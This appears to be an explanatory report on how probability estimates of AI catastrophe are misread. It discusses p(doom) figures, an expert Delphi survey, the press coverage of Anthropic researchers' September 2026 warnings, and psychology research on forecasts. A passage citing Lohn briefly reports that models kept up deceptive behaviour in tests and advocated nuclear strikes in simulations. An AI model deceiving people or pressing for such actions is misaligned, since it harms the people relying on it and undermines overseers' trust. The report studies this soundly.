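# How policymakers and the public misread probabilistic statements about AI risk

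## What a probability of AI catastrophe says

When an interviewer asks how dangerous artificial intelligence is, many AI researchers and company heads answer with a percentage. This is their estimate of how likely AI is to cause some very large harm, anything from a disaster with a million deaths to the extinction of humanity. People in the field call this probability p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. According to Scribner, who writes for the news site Axios, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

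Legislators, officials and voters mostly see probabilities of AI catastrophe in headlines and interviews, and they often mistake them for predictions that catastrophe is coming or measures of how frightened the speaker is. These probabilities are hard to interpret partly because an AI catastrophe will happen once or never. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2036 is giving a single-event probability. By the end of 2036 the catastrophe will either have happened or not, and neither outcome will show that the chance was 10 percent. The forecaster means that catastrophe seems to them about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. They think it probably won't happen, but they wouldn't consider it a freak event if it did.

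### What the number rests on

An insurer who puts a young driver's chance of a crash this year at 1 in 20 has counted crashes among thousands of young drivers. Statisticians call this group the reference class, and counting a different group would have produced a different number. Counting is the strongest basis for a probability, but it needs many past cases.

An engineer can sometimes estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened. Suppose the main gate of a dam jams in 1 flood out of 100, and the backup gate fails in 1 out of 50 of those cases. Then water goes over the top in 1 flood out of 5,000. That figure comes from a model, and it is only as good as the two failure rates and the assumption that nothing else can go wrong.

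When neither a count nor a model covers the whole event, as with AI catastrophe, someone has to weigh the arguments and choose a probability by judgement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that cyber intrusions happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics, whereas existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events. Researchers have measured some relevant behaviour. Lohn mentions evidence that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time, and an analysis in which models advocated tactical nuclear strikes in 95 percent of simulations. These are frequencies of behaviour in tests, and estimating the chance of a catastrophe from them still requires someone to judge how real crises would unfold and how far people would defer to a machine's advice. Critics who think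 such judgements are too unreliable to publish are questioning the evidence behind the number, which is a separate matter from what the number means.

### The five parts of a complete statement

"There is a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" leaves out nearly everything a reader would need in order to compare the figure with another or act on it. A complete statement gives the event, the time span, the conditions assumed, whose judgement it is, and what the judgement rests on. An imaginary forecaster might complete the bare figure like this:

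> I think there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems will kill more than one million people between January 2027 and December 2036 if governments and companies keep their current safety rules. This is my own judgement and isn't based on a model or a record of similar events.

Few published figures come with all of this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025, on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Experts rated the risks in their own areas of expertise by dividing their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

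The panel estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would cause "catastrophic" harm between late 2025 and late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The panel considered two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The highest probability was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation. For this risk, the panel's average was 21.5 percent without new safeguards (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 12 percent with them. Changing only the assumed safeguards lowered the estimate by almost half. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 percent without new safeguards,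 and five stayed above 10 percent with them.

This statement is still imprecise. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards brief, and concede that different experts may have pictured different policies. The event also covers several kinds of harm, since a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths would qualify. Other writers use a much higher threshold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and existential when humanity could never recover. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced figures of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The 21.5 percent and 0.35 percent figures are probabilities of different events, though the threshold may not explain the whole gap, because different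 people answered in the tournaments.

Readers also cannot add up the 24 figures. The researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If eighteen risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If the categories overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent.

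### Calibration

Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events then happen. Take ten invented forecasts of rain:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain given | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
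| Did it rain? | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The forecaster gave 20 percent on five days, and it rained on one of them. She gave 80 percent on the other five, and it rained on four. Her forecasts match the frequencies exactly. Days 4 and 6 look like mistakes, yet she needs them: had it stayed dry on every 20 percent day, the right figure for those days would have been closer to zero. (Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a real forecaster, who could get this record by luck.)

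Nobody can fill in such a table for AI catastrophe, because there is no series of cases. We can only check a person's forecasts on other questions, such as elections or next year's AI benchmark scores. It is an open question whether skill at those forecasts carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

### Expected loss

A person can think a disaster unlikely and still want to spend a great deal to prevent it. The usual explanation is expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, which advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to allocate effort accordingly.

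Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, and a $2 billion safety measure would cut that chance to 5 percent. The measure would lower the expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, so it is worth buying. Imagine a hundred worlds in which someone buys it. In ninety of them the disaster would not have happened even without the measure, in five the measure prevents it, and in five it happens anyway. The $2 billion makes no difference to the outcome in 95 of these worlds, but spending it was a sound decision in all of them.

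Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). A passenger can refuse to board without believing that the bus will crash, since nine in ten such buses would arrive.

Multiplying a loss by its probability works best for someone who faces many risks and can make up for bad years with good ones, but nobody can recover from extinction. Hinton told the Guardian that if AI takes over "you don't get a second chance". Some people therefore give such a loss more weight than they would by multiplying alone. Others distrust multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss, because the result can be used to justify almost anything.

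### How far the published figures differ

The p(doom) estimates in Scribner's list range from 10 percent, the low end of Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, to 99.99 percent, given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. A similar collection, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, warns that the estimates vary in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom, so direct comparisons require caution. The best-known figures differ in these ways.

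In 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton to estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and he answered that it lay between naught and 100 percent and was "not inconceivable". A blog post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, reprints the exchange because news articles often left out the context. By the end of 2024 he had settled on 10 to 20 percent, but the event it referred to varied. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) mentions extinction within three decades in one sentence and attaches the 10 to 20 percent to "catastrophic consequences for humanity" in the next. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, the same range is the chance that AI systems take over, with no date. Another Fortune article ties it to human extinction after the development of superintelligence, a condition that most retellings drop. Digital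 Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* gives his estimate as 20 percent for catastrophic harm within 20 years. These cannot all be the same estimate, since anyone who thinks that people might survive an AI takeover should give extinction a lower probability than takeover.

Two of the five parts, the event and the time span, change from one report to the next, and a third, the conditions, is mostly missing. The only part Hinton is always clear about is what the figure is based on. He told CNN in August 2026, Scribner reports, that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In September he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying did not seem unreasonable, that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, and that 1 percent would be a silly figure, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Six weeks later, the headline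 of an El País interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), had him giving "a 1% chance it will destroy us". He may have changed his mind, or meant a different event or a shorter period, but the headline is not enough to tell which.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Scribner reports this estimate without specifying which outcomes count as catastrophic, by when they might happen, what policies it assumes or what it is based on.

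Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number. Scribner reports that he called any estimate a wild guess and p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This only ranks the two risks, so the probability a listener takes from it depends on how likely they think nuclear war is. It also lacks a time span and conditions. LeCun dismisses the worry but doesn't put the chance at zero.

Lohn opens with the widest gap in the literature, a factor of 250 between the median estimates of a "concerned" group (25 percent) and a group of "skeptics" (0.1 percent). The study behind these medians, from the spring of 2023, carefully defined the event as, by 2100, extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, though Lohn at one point calls it simply extinction. The study did not specify how society would respond to dangerous AI, so participants had to imagine this for themselves,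 and the two groups imagined it differently.

The organisers recruited eleven people a side because the sides disagreed, so the factor of 250 measures the distance between two chosen groups. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* describes a larger tournament in which AI experts gave a 3 percent probability of extinction by 2100 and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 percent, a difference of a factor of eight. The two groups from 2023 were much closer still on a broader question, whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent.

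The sceptics, who estimated 0.1 percent, did not deny the risk either. A 0.1 percent chance that all eight billion people alive will die is an expected loss of eight million lives. One of the sceptics argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity is 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Misreading, disagreeing and acting

Misreading a statement means taking it to mean something its author did not say. Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart of the Delphi study's highest figures. A reader who concludes from it that experts see a 21.5 percent chance of extinction by 2030 has misread them, because a large enough financial loss could count as the event they were judging.

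Disagreeing with an estimate is different from misreading it, though one speaker can do both. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and that the 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science". If Huang counted that range among the failed predictions, he misread it, because it covers the coming decades, which have hardly begun. In Constantin's account, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk and predicting nothing specific. Huang's complaint about science is a fair objection to the basis for the number, and Hinton concedes much of it when he describes the number as a gut feeling.

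People can act on a figure without misreading it. A minister can pay for safeguards against a 10 percent risk without mistaking it for a certainty, or tolerate the risk without mistaking it for zero. Cases are less clear when the speaker leaves out part of the claim. A reader who sees "10 percent" with no date and assumes it means this decade has misread the speaker, but the missing date made that mistake easy.

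## How an estimate becomes a yes-or-no claim: the September 2026 warnings

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Within hours, two of his former colleagues publicly backed him, and one gave an estimate as a percentage. Over the next week, journalists, broadcasters and members of Congress repeated, shortened and responded to their posts. The posts are only a few sentences long, so it is easy to compare each retelling with the original and see which qualifiers were dropped.

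### What the three researchers wrote

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed the post that caused most of the alarm, in which Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing what other people believe, and he gave no probability. "Could" fits a developer who puts the chance at 1 percent as well as one who puts it at 60 percent.

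Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, replied to Coxon about an hour and a half later. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, then added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He attributed the belief to a group but gave the probability only as his own estimate. That probability is a lower bound, so his estimate could be 11 percent or 80 percent. Of the five parts of a complete statement, Hubinger gave the event, the time span and the person judging, but left out the conditions and the basis.

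Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen "in the next few years". The chance of extinction or something similarly bad is at least as high as the chance of extinction alone, and may be much higher. Marks didn't list the other outcomes. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) found the phrase grimly funny because he could not think what would be as bad as extinction, but he then suggested a world in which AI dominates humanity without destroying it.

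The three also had different periods in mind. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. Coxon's deadline is the end of 2029 if "the decade" means the 2020s, which is how the Chinese technology site IT之家 translated it in *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). If the yearly risk were constant and came to exactly 10 percent over Hubinger's ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2029 would be 1 − 0.9^0.33, between 3 and 4 percent. Constant risk is a simplification, and Hubinger may believe that most of the risk comes early or late. But his figure can't simply be used as the missing number in Coxon's post, even though he began his reply by writing that Coxon was correct.

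Hubinger's post, which gave the figure, also got fewer views than Coxon's accusation. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports more than 150 million views by 10 September for Coxon's opening post, which accused the companies of gambling with people's lives and gave no estimate. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published the same day, shows 40.2 million views for Hubinger's post and 24.1 million for Coxon's "could kill us all" post.

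### The figure in the news

Hubinger's post is the best one to follow through the coverage because it was the only one with a number that the coverage could drop. VandeHei and Allen quoted it word for word in Axios the next morning. Three other outlets used it in headlines that day: Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and a San Francisco news site in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

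It also appeared in summaries of the affair by Scribner (2026) for Axios, in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*; by the Indian magazine Open, in *‘AI could kill us all’*; and by the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Two reports on the response in Washington followed on 11 September: Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) and Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). The table compares them with the original.

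| Where | Figure | Time span | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | >10% | "within the next decade" | his own ("I personally") |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | more than 10% | next 10 years | one researcher's |
| CBS News, headline | more than 10% | missing | one researcher's |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | within 10 years | one researcher's |
| VandeHei and Allen, headline | missing | missing | "Anthropic insiders" |
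| Scribner, summary | "in the double-digits" | missing | "Anthropic researchers" |
| Open Magazine, summary | "double-digit" | within a decade | "some experts", "privately" |
| paddo, summary | over 10% | "this decade" | the "alignment lead" |
| Reuters, headline | missing | missing | "Anthropic researchers" |
| Reuters, text | >10% | "within the next decade" | Hubinger's own |
| Solender, text | missing | "in the next decade" | "Anthropic insiders" |

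Of these ten retellings, only the Tom's Hardware headline and the Reuters text gave the figure and the time span and attributed the estimate to one person. Ten examples can't show how common such omissions are across the press. Several of the articles with incomplete headlines or summaries quote the post exactly further down, so readers who continued could find the full claim. Scribner, for instance, attributes "double-digits" odds to the researchers in general, then quotes Hubinger's own words in the next line.

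Changing the time span changes the estimate considerably. In the summary of his blog post, paddo writes that the alignment lead put the chance of extinction at "over 10% this decade", although he quotes the correct period in the body. Assuming constant risk, a 10 percent chance by the end of 2029 would mean a chance of about 27 percent over Hubinger's ten years. VandeHei and Allen made a similar mistake in their opening, where they wrote that all three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade".

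Coverage also changed the number of people behind the estimate, in both directions. Scribner attributed Hubinger's figure to several people. Open Magazine described it as something that experts "privately fear", though Hubinger had published it under his own name to an audience of millions. Constantin attributed the figure to Hubinger alone but took the "we" in Hubinger's other sentence to mean the company's staff. That is a natural guess, but Hubinger may have meant his team or, as Coxon had, the people building AI generally. Kanchwala, in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, and Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, presented a belief held by many developers as one person's warning, because their headlines leave out that Coxon was reporting what his colleagues thought.

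Some reports dropped Marks's parenthesis. Solender ends the quotation at "human extinction" without marking the cut, and Constantin paraphrases Marks without the parenthesis. Both versions make his claim stronger than it was. Maxwell's summary adds the words "without proper safeguards" to the 10 percent estimate, a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. An estimate of the risk if nobody takes precautions is different and less alarming, as the Delphi panel's two scenarios showed.

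Putting the number next to "could" changed the claim more subtly. Tom's Hardware and CBS News both wrote of a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans". Read literally, that means the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does. Hubinger almost certainly meant the latter, and IT之家 translated his sentence as the probability of this happening. Few readers will have noticed the difference, but anyone writing a poll question or a law would need to account for it.

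### Rounding up and rounding down

This coverage rarely states outright that AI "will" kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) has the word in its title, but in a question that allows only yes or no as an answer. The IT之家 headline puts "AI exterminates humanity" in quotation marks and omits the "may" that appears in the article. Benthall links to a post by the computer scientist Cal Newport whose web address contains the accusation that Anthropic "just threatened to kill billions of people". This misrepresents the researchers' warning about a risk as a threat.

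More often the exaggeration is in the timing or the unanimity. Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI could kill us all "Very Soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had expressed a serious but different worry. He had written that he didn't know his probabilities on literal extinction. He thought AI could go badly in a number of ways and that humanity would need luck to avoid them all.

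Some people rounded the estimate down by treating it as an expression of fear or another doomsday story. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, began "Another day, another doomsday AI post". According to Constantin, a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. The headline on Hall's Scientific American report, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, uses "fear" where Hubinger gave a probability, though researchers had also spoken of fear. Coxon had written that he heard senior people "express fear privately", and Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scared. A frightened person can still make a considered estimate, but readers who hear only about the fear don't learn the estimate.

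VandeHei and Allen overstated and then understated the warnings within one short article. After the opening that brought extinction forward to this decade, they called the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise", and assured readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure against an outcome yet, but his post was much less vague than most public statements on the subject, and Marks had written of the next few years.

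The speakers are partly responsible for this. Coxon and Marks themselves said "could", so anyone who concluded that insiders think AI could kill everyone understood them correctly. Hubinger put his most quotable sentence first, with an exclamation mark and no number. Two days later, Coxon compared the development of AI to "Terminator" in a television interview, which CBS News reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. Viewers who think of the film will remember its plot, which doesn't help them think in probabilities.

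### Congress

The members of Congress Solender quotes are fairly measured, despite the "panic" in his headline. Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Democrat, wanted to act "with urgency". Ted Lieu, another Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill to require a kill switch in AI systems, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session. Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking to reduce its risks. Reuters also reports that Senator Mark Kelly wanted Washington to wake up and that Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks".

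Senator Bernie Sanders, who already had a bill to pause AI development, wrote to his colleagues about "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity" and invited them to a briefing with Geoffrey Hinton and two others. Curi (2026), who saw the letter, reports in *Scoop* that Sanders cited Coxon's post, which gave no number.

None of these politicians said that AI will kill everyone or repeated the 10 percent figure in the remarks that Solender, Curi and Reuters quote, so it is impossible to tell whether they had taken in the figure or only the warning. Calling for a law doesn't settle this, since a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is reason enough to want a kill switch. Sanders had reached his position before Coxon resigned.

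The clearest misreading that Solender found came from the senior Democrat on a committee, who said of Coxon, anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. It is unclear what the lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong about. If the lawmaker doubted that AI developers hold this belief, several developers had just publicly confirmed that they do. If the lawmaker doubted the danger itself, that is a legitimate disagreement with the developers' judgement, but Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10 percent, and the others had said only that it "could" happen. Hubinger's figure is compatible with an almost 90 percent chance that humanity gets through the decade. Calling that an extreme prediction treats it as a forecast of extinction, which is much easier to dismiss.

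President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction and, according to IT之家, that he worried about the United States failing to win the AI race. He may think the chance of extinction is negligible, or that it is real but less pressing than the race. Neither view would be a misreading. Senator Bernie Moreno may not have misread the estimate either. In October, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, he wrote to the company's head, Dario Amodei, to complain of an "alarmist approach". He called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing'*). He objected to the effect of the words, which someone can do while understanding the estimate well.

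### Why qualifiers drop out

Tom's Hardware fitted the figure, the time span and the event into a fourteen-word headline despite the limited space, and CBS News needed two or three more words to do the same. Writers and readers both seem to find a claim easier to handle without its uncertainty. Psychologists have studied this mostly with weather forecasts and medical risks.

Some people look at a display of uncertainty and see a forecast of fixed values, a mistake that Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli of the University of Washington named "deterministic construal error." In experiments published in 2013, they gave volunteers temperature forecasts with an 80 percent interval, the range in which the temperature should fall eight times out of ten. A forecast might give a daytime high of 60 degrees with a range from 55 to 65. Some volunteers saw the range drawn as a bar or bracket, with a key explaining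 it. Of these, 36 percent took the upper end for the day's high and the lower end for the night's low, so they read the forecaster's uncertainty about one temperature as definite forecasts of two.

The mistake was far rarer when volunteers got the same range in words and numbers without a drawing. Joslyn and Savelli argue that people adopt the fixed reading because it is simpler and because they expect a weather forecast to give them a temperature. Many people similarly misread the cone that forecasters draw around a hurricane's likely path. The cone widens because the forecast gets less certain further ahead, but they think it shows the storm growing.

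These experiments do not show that readers turn 10 percent into "will". The volunteers saw ranges for a temperature, which was certain to have some value, whereas an AI catastrophe may not happen at all. People also know that forecasts are uncertain, since in an earlier survey by the same two researchers, those given a single temperature expected the real one to differ from it somewhat. But the cause of the error does carry over to AI. Someone who isn't expecting a probability will read it as the kind of statement they do expect, and a key or a caveat doesn't reliably stop them. In September 2026 many readers were expecting either an alarm or a publicity stunt. Since the volunteers understood plain text much better, a sentence that states the number is probably safer than a chart.

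People also tend to forget the exact number. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, the psychologists behind fuzzy-trace theory, hold that people remember both the exact words and figures of a statement and its gist, the meaning they took from it. The exact wording fades quickly and the gist lasts, so after a few days people reason from the gist. Andrew Lloyd and colleagues saw something like this in British patients whose surgeons had offered them an operation on a neck artery to prevent strokes. The patients' own estimates of the risks often bore little relation to the figures the surgeons had quoted.

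The gist people take from a risk tends to be very coarse, often no more than "some" or "none". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrated this in 1981 by asking people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants got the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 percent chose the gamble.

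Reyna and Brainerd suggested that people had reduced the first version to a choice between "some people live" and "some live or nobody does", and the second to a choice between "some people die" and "nobody dies or some do". These summaries lead to different choices. To test this, the researchers cut the part about saving nobody and described the gamble only as a one-third chance of saving 600. The other two-thirds were implied, so the arithmetic did not change, but people no longer preferred certainty in one version and the gamble in the other. When the researchers kept only the part with the zero, the difference between the versions grew. People had been responding more to the contrast between some and none than to the numbers.

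The gist of the estimate in Hubinger's post, "more than 10 percent within a decade", is that AI might kill everyone. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 has the same gist. Someone who remembers only the gist can't tell the two estimates apart, and will believe either that the experts agree or that the sceptics are in denial. Journalists passed on the gist, which helps explain why the September coverage usually kept the word "could" but often left out the figure.

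The gist can be as good a guide as the number. Reyna points out that experienced doctors rely on gist more than novices do and make good decisions with it. "A real chance of losing everything, and nobody has a plan" is a fair gist of what Hubinger wrote. It is enough to justify a hearing, but not to choose between a kill switch and a pause, or to notice if his estimate halves by next year.

### A European forecast without its "could"

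In the American case the speakers had hedged, and the hedges got lost in the retelling. In Brussels the year before, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, left out the hedges herself. At the European Union's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, she said that when the current budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

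Her statement has a date and a speaker but few other specifics. "Approach human reasoning" could describe a machine that passes a law exam or one that can replace any lawyer. She gave no probability, though "expect" normally means at least more likely than not.

When asked for the documents behind the claim, the Commission pointed to public remarks by the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei's best-known statement on timing is in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which says that powerful AI, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. If the Commission's date came from this essay, someone kept the earliest date and dropped both the "could" and the possibility of a long delay.

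In November 2025 dozens of scientists, many of them specialists in human cognition, asked von der Leyen in an open letter to retract the statement. They objected that she had relied on marketing by companies with a profit motive instead of evidence. Their objection, like Jensen Huang's complaint about Hinton's figure, was about the basis of a forecast, and it would have applied even if she had repeated every hedge. A company head's interest in a forecast is a reason to look for other support, though it doesn't make the forecast false, and the Commission cited little that was independent of the industry.

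Von der Leyen was arguing that the next seven-year budget should leave room for surprises, because nobody could say where innovation would lead by the end of it. A 20 percent chance that AI would reach human-level reasoning within a few years would have supported that argument almost as well as saying she expected it in 2026. AI has advanced so quickly since May 2025 that some people will think her date was about right, but that progress doesn't change the answer to the scientists' question about what she based it on at the time.

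## Probability of what: the missing reference class

A reader can know the number, the date and the forecaster and still not know what the number is a percentage of. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is the chance that one event happens to the whole world. A chatbot maker's figure might be the chance of harm in a single conversation, or in a year of use by all its users. These figures have different reference classes, and when a speaker doesn't name the reference class, listeners supply their own. Psychologists have learned most about this from rain forecasts, which Americans have heard as percentages since 1965.

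### A 30 percent chance of rain

In the 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from precipitation forecasts because they believed the public didn't understand them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) saw that earlier studies had failed to separate two possible mistakes, misunderstanding the number and misunderstanding the event it referred to. In May 1979 they gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students.

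Most participants understood the number. For a 20 percent forecast, 65 percent correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain. Another 21 percent thought it would rain exactly twice on ten such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". For an 80 percent forecast, 90 percent chose the right answer, but the question was easy because that answer nearly repeated the forecast.

Respondents did much worse at identifying the event that the probability referred to. American forecasters mean the chance of measurable rain at any one point in the forecast area, such as your house. Only 39 percent chose this reading of a 30 percent forecast, while 56 percent took it for the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Using words instead of numbers did not help, as only 28 percent identified the right event when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today". The sample was too small and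 too young to represent Americans in general, but its answers did not support dropping percentages.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, thought that people were confused mainly because nobody had told them the reference class. In the autumn of 2002 they approached 750 people in public places in five cities and asked them to imagine a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Each person picked the most and the least appropriate of three readings:

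- It will rain tomorrow in 30 percent of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30 percent of the time.
- It will rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow.

The researchers counted "days like tomorrow" as the correct reading of a 30% chance of rain, meaning that when the weather is as it is today, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. Anyone who thinks the 30% refers to time or region believes that it will certainly rain tomorrow and wonders only how long or where.

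| City | People asked | Rain percentages in the mass media | Share choosing "days" | Favourite reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | about two-thirds | days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | a fifth to a third | time |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | a fifth to a third | time |
| Milan | 203 | only on the internet | a fifth to a third | time |
| Athens | 108 | none | a fifth to a third | time |

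About a quarter of the New Yorkers took the percentage to refer to time, and a few took it to refer to the region. Across the European cities, time was the most common reading and region the second, and people most often named "days" as the least appropriate. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

Familiarity explains little of this. People in Amsterdam had seen rain percentages for 27 years and did about as well as people in Athens, where forecasts didn't use them. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose "days" (a correlation of 0.2). The Dutch weather institute may have misled people by explaining chances of 30 to 70 percent on its website as both "possible" and "in some places".

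Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters. He discovered this only after he began explaining the risk in terms of ten patients, which seemed to worry people less, and then asked what they had understood before.

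### What the forecasters mean

"Days like tomorrow" is itself a simplification. In 2008 the National Weather Service, in *Explaining "Probability of Precipitation"*, gave the American public this formula:

> chance of rain = C × A

Forecasters calculate the chance of rain by multiplying their confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area by the share of the area they expect to get wet if it does. A forecaster who is 50 percent sure of rain, and expects any rain to reach 80 percent of the area, announces a 40 percent chance (0.5 × 0.8). A forecaster who is certain of rain but expects it to reach only 40 percent of the area also announces 40 percent.

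These two forecasts are equivalent for someone who will spend the day in one garden. But an official who must send out a crew if it rains anywhere faces a 50 percent chance in one case and certainty in the other, and she can't tell from the published figure which applies.

Under this formula, the people who chose "30 percent of the region" were also partly right. Schaefer and Livingston (1988), in *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, a note for Weather Service forecasters, imagine an area full of rain gauges and define the forecast as the average of each gauge's chance of getting wet. If three gauges have chances of 10, 30 and 50 percent, the forecast is 30 percent. That average is also the share of gauges the forecaster should expect to get wet, so over a large number of perfect 30 percent forecasts, rain would cover 30 percent of the area on average. The respondents' answer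 is therefore correct as a long-run average, but it is wrong as a description of tomorrow, when rain might cover the whole region or none of it.

Experts have disagreed about this too. Schaefer and Livingston quote a mathematician who asked a small sample of atmospheric scientists in the 1960s what American rain probabilities meant and found no consensus. The National Weather Service has since removed the formula from its page, which now explains the figure as the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain at the forecast point.

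### Later tests of the public

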